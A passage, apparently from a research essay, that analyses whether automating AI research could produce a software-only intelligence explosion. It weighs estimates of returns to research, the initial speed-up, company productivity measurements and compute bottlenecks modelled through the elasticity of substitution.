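With a one-for-one conversion, every calculation gives an r below 1. With a two-for-one conversion, three give an r clearly above 1, one gives an r at the threshold of 1, and only the OpenAI data with the older rate of software progress still give an r well below 1.

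### What a smarter researcher is worth

Greenblatt's first estimate of the conversion was about 1.1, which would have left his corrected r at 0.99. He based it on the running cost and speed of AI models. He guessed that doubling algorithmic efficiency is about as hard as cutting the cost of running a given model 2.4-fold, which would also make the model smaller and somewhat faster. After a discount for working in parallel, the extra copies and speed amount to almost exactly one doubling of labour, with the AI no smarter than before. He raised the estimate slightly above 1 because developers could put some of their effort into speed and ability where that is more effective.

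Davidson replied that this left out most of the benefit. He argued that doubling training compute doubles an AI's useful output one to two times, because the resulting model is more capable, and that better algorithms also let models run on less compute. In his calculation, r equals 1 at about 1.7 doublings of labour. The small machine-learning experiments, which he trusts more, give the same figure, so they put r almost exactly at the threshold.

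Another participant in the exchange argued from differences among people. The very best researchers may get ten times as much out of each experiment as researchers at the 90th percentile of their profession, although their brains are nearly the same size and they have similar amounts of experience. If such small differences matter so much, modest improvements to an AI could make it a far better researcher. Greenblatt thought this argument might raise his conversion to about 1.3, and he moved to about 2 after Davidson's reply.

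Even then, an r of 1.8 may be too high. Davidson's two doublings refer to AIs working in parallel, whereas Greenblatt had already discounted human labour for the inefficiency of parallel work. Applying the same discount to the AI workforce turns two doublings into 1.4 and lowers r to about 1.3, which is still above 1.

Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether being twice as smart is as useful as having twice as many researchers. They add that the adjustment could instead lower r, because if intelligence is what research produces, as well as what makes researchers productive, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Chan and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. In that case, a gain in ability could be worth more than any equivalent number of researchers would suggest.

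### The case for steeper diminishing returns

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Steeply diminishing returns to research would support this view, and there are signs of them in AI. As Tadepalli notes, researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and nobody can make either discovery again. The chess estimate also points towards more steeply diminishing returns.

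In the growth law, β represents how much progress slows as problems get harder. If β were 0.30 instead of Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 0.25, r would be exactly 1 and the acceleration would disappear. None of the historical data can distinguish the two values.

AI keeps improving quickly, and lately faster than before, but this is weaker evidence against steep diminishing returns than it looks. Spending on researchers and chips has also risen quickly, and progress can be rapid despite steep diminishing returns if inputs grow fast enough. Chan and colleagues make a better argument by comparing progress with research input. They conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but acknowledge that the finding relies on limited data and simplified models. However, their calculation leaves out limits on compute, and correcting for those limits pushes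 Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

Greenblatt questions the steady decline in returns that Davidson assumes in his last adjustment. Based partly on the history of semiconductors, he tentatively expects returns to hold up for longer and then fall sharply near the limits of the technology. If he is right, r at full automation would be closer to 1.7 than 1.2. Davidson pointed out that nobody knows how close semiconductors are to their limits.

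Naam could also be right about timing even if r is above 1, because r describes only what happens once AI can do all the work of human researchers. AI cannot do that yet, so an explosion may be far off. Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, has since come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should centre on this question (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

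## How much automation speeds up research at the start

While r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, the starting pace depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over all of it. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought call this the initial speed-up, and their central estimate is 8. At that value, software that had been doubling every three months, measured in worker equivalents, would double in 11 days.

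If the initial speed-up were twice as large, every later doubling would take half as long and progress would peak at twice the pace. Software would still improve by the same total amount, and acceleration would end at the same level of software. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement in worker equivalents, would take with p at 0.3 and r constant. Ten doublings took 30 months at the old pace.

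| Initial speed-up | First doubling | Ten doublings if r is 0.6 | Ten doublings if r is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6–7 weeks | 30 months | 13 months |
| 8 | 11 days | 7.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 32 | 3 days | 1.9 months | 3–4 weeks |

A speed-up of 8 with an r of 0.6 covers this distance sooner than a speed-up of 2 with an r of 1.2, even though progress slows down in the first case and accelerates in the second. In the first case, software would double 15 times in about 18 months before progress fell back to its pre-automation pace.

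The initial speed-up and r are still related, because both are larger if extra labour speeds up research a lot. In the growth law, that effect depends on labour's share (α) and the losses from parallel work (λ). Only r depends on β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, because the initial speed-up compares two paces of research at the same level of software.

### How much labour automation adds

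Full automation could increase research labour by very different amounts, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore stipulate that 30 AIs replace each human researcher, and that each AI is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could actually run. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's workday:

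10¹³ tokens a day / (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they estimate a workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million people. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. At a company with 2,000 of them, Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase would produce the equivalent of 1.8 million, just below that range.

The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current systems. If it cost ten times as much, the workforce would be a tenth of the size. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI uses all of its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

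### From more labour to faster progress

Multiplying labour by 900 would make research less than 900 times as fast, because the AI researchers would share a fixed stock of chips and sometimes duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden compare several ways of estimating the speed-up.

Five AI researchers answered a survey that used the same definition of automation. When asked directly how much faster overall AI progress would become, they gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software would have to improve 10 times as fast to produce that speedup by itself. When the researchers estimated separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, the mean rose to 14, or 28 for software. Considering each source separately may have reminded them of gains they had overlooked or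 led them to count some twice.

*AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives another estimate, a 21-fold speed-up. They interviewed AI researchers about working with less compute, since a larger workforce on the same chips leaves less for each worker. The researchers thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, and Kokotajlo and colleagues derived the speed-up from this answer and a few further assumptions. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the tenfold cut that the interviews asked about. With 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, compute per unit of thinking would fall 900-fold.

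*AI 2027* also adds up specific gains from abundant AI labour, including smaller experiments, better choices about which experiments to run, and less wasted compute. This method gives a speed-up of 5 times for a "superhuman coder" and 417 times for a "superhuman AI researcher". Davidson and Houlden think their definition is probably closer to the coder, which programs as well as the best people but has weaker research judgement. Superhuman AI researchers are as numerous and fast as the AIs in their definition, but each matches the best human researcher. So the estimated speed-up depends heavily on assuming that AI is only as capable as the people it replaces.

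If a company had 30 times fewer researchers and each thought 30 times more slowly, its progress would presumably slow a great deal. This thought experiment suggests that having 30 times more researchers who each think 30 times faster would speed progress up a great deal. It doesn't show by how much, and the speedup need not equal the slowdown. For example, if a laboratory's machines are all busy, losing staff could slow its research badly, while hiring more might speed it up only a little.

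The last method uses a simple production model with Davidson and Houlden's middle values, 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. It treats the extra researchers and the extra speed separately:

30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8

30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

total speed-up: 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 15

Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. However, the growth law that Davidson and Houlden use for the rest of the episode applies λ to all research input, including speed, which gives a speed-up of 900^0.3, or about 7.7. If labour's share, α, were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the speed-up in the simple model would fall from 15 to about 4, and r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

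| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey of five researchers, overall answer | 10 |
| Survey of five researchers, separate sources of gain | 28 |
| Interviews about working with less compute | 21 |
| *AI 2027*'s itemised gains, superhuman coder | 5 |
| *AI 2027*'s itemised gains, superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| Simple production model | 15 |

Davidson and Houlden adopt a range from 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. Each doubling in that range, such as 2 to 4 or 16 to 32, has a one-in-four chance, and the median is 8. They chose a median below most of the estimates because weaker AI systems will have sped up research and found some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives.

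### What companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish data on how AI affects their own research, but these data cover people working with AI, not the initial speed-up in research that no longer needs people.

The most direct evidence about the pace of progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

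METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The index is better evidence of faster progress than counts of code or working hours because it measures the models that research produces. But much of the index covers tasks with clear answers, and people still direct the research.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed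 its early-warning threshold.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. Even if an agent did as much in a workday as a person, total labour would have risen only about fourfold, compared with 900-fold in Davidson and Houlden's definition. With four times as many workers and nothing else changed, their simple model gives a speed-up of about 1.5.

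OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because researchers will spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, so the record wasn't necessarily due to agents.

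The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate doesn't indicate what share of all research the agents could do.

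*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, Anthropic, September 2026) instead measures the share of work that AI does. Chan and colleagues take from it that AI did 26% of research and development by itself in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The speed-up would be 10 times if the share were 90%, and 100 times if it were 99%. A measurement at 26% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of automating the last few tasks.

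Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that each researcher's effective output therefore at least doubled, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3.

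Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the survey behind this figure corresponds to any particular measure of productivity. METR (2026) gave little weight to a different Anthropic staff survey because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even a true fourfold gain in each researcher's speed would only double the pace of progress in Davidson and Houlden's simple model, where the pace rises with the square root of that speed.

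### How close current systems are to sustained acceleration

For progress to keep accelerating, each further improvement in AI has to add enough to research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much is enough. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This could in principle begin while people still do some of the research. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

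return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the first number at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research input have each tripled every year. The third is about 6.5, which means a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

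By their rough estimate, the actual gain has been smaller than the condition requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9% to their productivity, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

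But the threshold is uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates, and research input still triples, the threshold falls to a little over 9%, almost exactly the current estimate. Research input may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, two of its co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

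The gain per point is probably rising, too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis and think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

Crossing it might produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would stall unless AI could also improve the other process. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency, for instance, can get at most twice as fast.

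The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at improving algorithms and at other work whose results are easy to check, without improving as quickly in the wider range of abilities that matter to the economy.

### Gains made before full automation

Davidson and Houlden's speed-up of 2 to 32 from full automation is relative to the pace in 2020–2024. The jump when full automation arrives could be much smaller, because AI will have sped up research before then. In their example, AI that can do all the research makes software progress 30 times as fast, but earlier systems had already made it 10 times as fast, so the final step adds only a factor of 3.

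METR's estimates give a rough idea of how much of the speed-up may already have happened. If hardware and software each supplied half of the old pace of progress, hardware still contributes the same amount, and the overall pace has doubled, then software is improving three times as fast as before. Reaching Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 8 would then require software progress to speed up by a further factor of about 2.7. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, software would be improving 1.8 times as fast, and the remaining factor would be about 4.4. These are only illustrations, partly because METR's baseline is more recent than Davidson and Houlden's.

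Early gains also use up some of the available improvements, so Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 1.7 to 1.2. They acknowledge that their main simulation may still overestimate the size of the explosion, because it applies the whole speed-up at the start.

They therefore also model a gradual build-up, in which AI at first adds 10% to the pace of software progress and its contribution grows over five years to the full initial speed-up. Since this version includes the progress made before full automation, it starts with r at 1.7 and software three orders of magnitude further from its limits than in the main version. It gives a higher chance of very rapid progress. The total improvement can therefore be larger even if the jump at full automation is smaller, and part of that improvement would happen while people were still doing some of the research.

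## Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they try it. To test a new training method, they train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes chips. In a software-only singularity, the research workforce grows but the number of chips doesn't, so AI researchers could have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Researchers who think harder about their experiments can save some compute by discarding weak ideas before testing them, working with smaller models, or stopping failing runs early. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson gives the sceptic's reply that these savings run out. On this view, even once experiments are as efficient as possible, each improvement takes more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips slows.

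The growth law that Davidson and Houlden use cannot settle this dispute, because it assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for missing compute. Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this possibility out of the model.

### What the elasticity of substitution does

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its use of compute relative to labour by σ%. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher σ is, the more easily labour can replace compute.

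The standard formula with a constant elasticity combines labour, L, and compute, C, into research input, R:

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As before, α is the weight on labour. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and only the compute term remains. With compute set to 1 and equal weights, research input can never exceed

0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

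If compute is fixed and has the same weight as labor, an unlimited number of researchers could only double research input when the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5. The ceiling rises to 16 times the current input at a σ of 0.8 and about 500 times at 0.9, and there is no ceiling at a σ of 1. If compute instead has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending, the ceiling at a σ of 0.8 falls from 16 times to 5.

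Davidson treats these ceilings as the maximum speed-up in software progress. Under the growth law, the maximum is lower because some research effort is lost when more work is done in parallel. With λ at 0.6, multiplying research input by 16 speeds up progress only about 5 times, and multiplying it by 500 speeds up progress about 42 times.

### A bottleneck that arrives partway

Acceleration may still occur when σ is below 1, but only for a limited time. In the growth law, r is proportional to labour's share, which is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. This share is constant when σ is 1, but when σ is lower it shrinks as the AI workforce grows, because compute becomes scarcer relative to labour.

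As an illustration, suppose that r is 1.7 when the feedback loop starts, labour and compute have equal weights, and σ is 0.8. Labour's share starts at 0.5, and r reaches 1 when the share has fallen to 0.5/1.7, or about 0.29. With compute and the starting workforce both set to 1, the share is

1 / (1 + L^(1/σ − 1)) = 1 / (1 + L^0.25)

It falls to 0.29 when L^0.25 is 2.4, so L is about 33. Progress therefore accelerates while the AI workforce grows 33-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and then begins to slow. The bottleneck shortens the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. With two doublings of workers for each doubling of training efficiency, the 33-fold growth corresponds to only about a sixfold gain in training efficiency.

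The acceleration would also be mild. With λ at 0.6, software would be improving about 23% faster at the peak than at the start. If σ were 1, it would be improving 54% faster by the same point and would still be speeding up.

Repeating the calculation with other values of σ shows how strongly the length of the acceleration depends on it. The calculation holds everything else constant, including the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

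| σ | Ceiling on research input | Growth in AI labour before r falls from 1.7 to 1 | Growth before r falls from 1.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 7.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 33 times | 3.8 times |
| 0.9 | about 500 times | about 2,600 times | 21 times |
| 1 | none | no limit | no limit |

The result also depends on when the weights are equal. The illustration assumes they are equal after AI has taken over the research. If they are instead equal while humans do the research, and automation then multiplies research labour 900-fold at once, labour's share drops to 0.15 and r to about 0.5 before the feedback loop begins. Research would still jump to about 3.5 times its old pace, but it would then slow down, because the initial jump in labour would already have moved past the range over which progress would have accelerated.

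### The argument from the rest of the economy

Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a software-only singularity is unlikely because research needs data from experiments, which labour cannot easily replace. If research needed only researchers, they would consider such a singularity about as likely as not. Among the areas of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as evidence that experiments matter, though they grant that it doesn't show how well labour could replace them.

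Erdil and Barnett rely on estimates of σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. They say this is low enough to end a software-only singularity after "less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency. They don't show the calculation, and Davidson says he isn't sure where the figure comes from, but the illustration above gives a similar answer. If r starts at 1.7 and σ is 0.7, acceleration ends after the workforce has grown 7.7-fold.

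They also point out that researchers have automated parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and lately AI coding tools, without setting off an explosion of progress. They describe all this evidence as low-quality and don't rule out that AI research is unusual.

Davidson objects to using estimates of σ from other industries. The ones he has heard of imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. The data behind them often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, but labour could grow by many orders of magnitude in an intelligence explosion. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones, and ability matters more in research than in most factory work.

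Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms eventually invent production methods suited to their most abundant inputs. A factory might take years or decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. Limited compute might then slow research at first but soon have much less effect.

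Davidson estimates ρ by asking how much faster software would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but no new chips. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below 10 times and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower maximum.

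Davidson infers that compute is unlikely to block an explosion early on, because within this range research input rises in much the same way until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But acceleration depends on how much the next increase in labour adds to research input, and that declines sooner. An acceleration that began with r at 1.7 would end after the workforce had grown 80-fold if σ were at the bottom of his range, or about 6,300-fold if σ were 0.91, near the middle. So even if he is right about σ, the acceleration could last less than two orders of magnitude of growth in worker equivalents.

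Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. He added that he might not disagree with Epoch AI about the overall conclusion.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to exchange. The first model therefore fits

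ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

It estimates σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. This suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes, in which case a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models (its research compute divided by its training compute). The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would not improve algorithms faster.

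The same spending supports opposite conclusions because one model uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment at full scale. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if compute were replacing labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share on these experiments, as they would if the experiments were essential.

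The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the model's close fit to the data is only weak evidence for it. Headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements and Glassdoor.

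In the second model, σ stayed close to or below zero in every check. The first model's estimates were less stable. With data only from 2020 onwards, its estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out values below 1. The estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu counted better algorithms as making research compute cheaper. They call this result qualitatively similar, even though it puts σ below the threshold of 1 instead of above it.

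In their theory, if σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider this fairly implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion. But the condition applies to growth without end, so it doesn't rule out a temporary acceleration like the one in the illustration.

### Whether useful experiments must keep growing

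Davidson also objects to the bottleneck because research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better software makes more experiments possible. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Eth and Davidson rely on the same point when they argue that progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

If he is right, a low σ is much less of an obstacle. Suppose each doubling of training efficiency yields two doublings of AI labour and one doubling of experiments. Research input then always grows at least half as fast as labour, measured in doublings. It grew half as fast at the start of the illustration, when r was 1.7, so r would never fall below 1.7, however low σ was. The same reasoning applies to Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89, which assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment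 needs. If they do, the number of experiments isn't fixed.

The objection fails if only experiments close in size to the leading models are useful. Better algorithms improve the efficiency of the leading model's training run and the experiments equally, so a company that uses the gain to train a more capable model can't run more experiments at that level than before. It could postpone the problem by keeping its leading model at the same ability for a while and studying versions of it that need less computing power.

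Davidson answers that the number of full-scale experiments has already fallen a great deal, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He argues that if these experiments were essential, progress would have slowed over the past decade, and it hasn't. This is good evidence that researchers can manage with fewer full-scale experiments. It is weaker evidence that labour alone would be enough, because the experiments they did run kept getting larger, which wouldn't happen on fixed hardware.

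Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed. They say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it's unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

One reason to expect that experiments must be large is that some of the most valuable algorithms look unimpressive in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, an older network design. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

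Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the difference to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion instead of putting most of their extra compute into size. At about 10²² operations, the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla and 2.6-fold from everything else, or about 3,360-fold in all. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale.

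The study extrapolated these figures from models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It also stops in 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. But it may understate the importance of scale in at least one case. It puts the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, at a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which grew with compute.

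The *Notes* use an earlier version of these results to estimate progress on fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but it would have doubled only about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the gain at that fixed size would have come from the Transformer. Using the slower pace would multiply estimates of r by 7/13, or 0.54. Davidson and Houlden had already multiplied theirs by 9/16, or 0.56, to allow for growing hardware, so their estimate of 1.7 shouldn't be cut again for the same reason.

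Discovering new algorithms is a separate problem. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers may not recognise an important algorithm until they have used a lot of compute on it, and that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss what this means for automated researchers with little compute for experiments in Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*. A million AI researchers who each had a small share of the company's chips might reject an algorithm as important as the Transformer because it barely beat the existing design in their tests.

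Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. The *Notes* describe research that found that filtering training data for quality helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

However, an algorithm that is valuable at large scale may still be discoverable at small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek's models work best in large training runs. It also claimed that such advances needed large amounts of compute to develop. A reader of the LessWrong version disputed this, pointing out that researchers first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale. The Transformer already beat the LSTM about sixfold in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons, so researchers could have spotted its advantage at that scale, even if they could not have known how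 large it would become.

Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely, according to the *Notes*. If each new level of compute makes new algorithms useful, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at current or future scales. An explosion that began after training runs had grown to 10³² operations might draw on many improvements that were unavailable at 10²⁷. But an explosion at a scale that researchers had already explored thoroughly could run out of improvements early.

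### Learning more from each experiment

AI researchers could get round the limit by relying on smaller experiments. Greenblatt considers a company that uses 20% of its compute to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments, so each AI has only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. If better software reduces the compute each AI needs and the company runs more of them, each one's share of the chips shrinks. The compute needed for experiments that take a fixed number of steps on an existing model falls at the same rate, so they still fit within that share. The compute needed to train new models from scratch probably doesn't fall as fast, so those experiments would have to shrink relative to the company's largest training runs. Greenblatt regards this as a real concern but doesn't think it would prevent a substantial number of orders of magnitude of progress.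 The concern also disappears to the extent that the company makes its AIs smarter instead of more numerous.

Small experiments can replace large ones only to the extent that researchers can extrapolate from their results. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, researchers who can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small runs already works in some cases and could plausibly improve with more research.

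Better judgement about which experiments to run would act like extra compute in the formula, because researchers would learn more from each run. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, which asked what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast.

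Kokotajlo calls this ability research taste and thinks it could drive an explosion by itself. He starts from the tenfold gap between the best researchers and those at the 90th percentile, and sees no sign that human ability is approaching a limit. Evolution has explored only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so he expects that some minds close to the human design would be far better at research. If doubling their taste let AI researchers double it again in less time, taste would grow faster and faster. With enough of it, they could learn what they needed from experiments others had already run.

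Greenblatt describes how a company might train such judgement. It could have AIs predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than people could practise on, and score the predictions against the actual results. It could then run only the experiments whose results the AIs could not predict. Greenblatt has no firm view on how much this would raise the returns to better algorithms.

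The argument gives better evidence that judgement can improve than that it would improve quickly. A tenfold gap between good and outstanding scientists may partly reflect luck, colleagues and access to equipment. Even if it reflects judgement alone, it doesn't follow that each doubling in the quality of judgement would come sooner than the last, as Kokotajlo's explosion requires. Models trained on past experiments could also fail to predict results for designs unlike any in the record, where predictions matter most.

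Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would replace the ratio of one-third that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. They also want tests of how well algorithms found in small runs carry over to large ones, but testing this at the scale of the leading models would take a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford.

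## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

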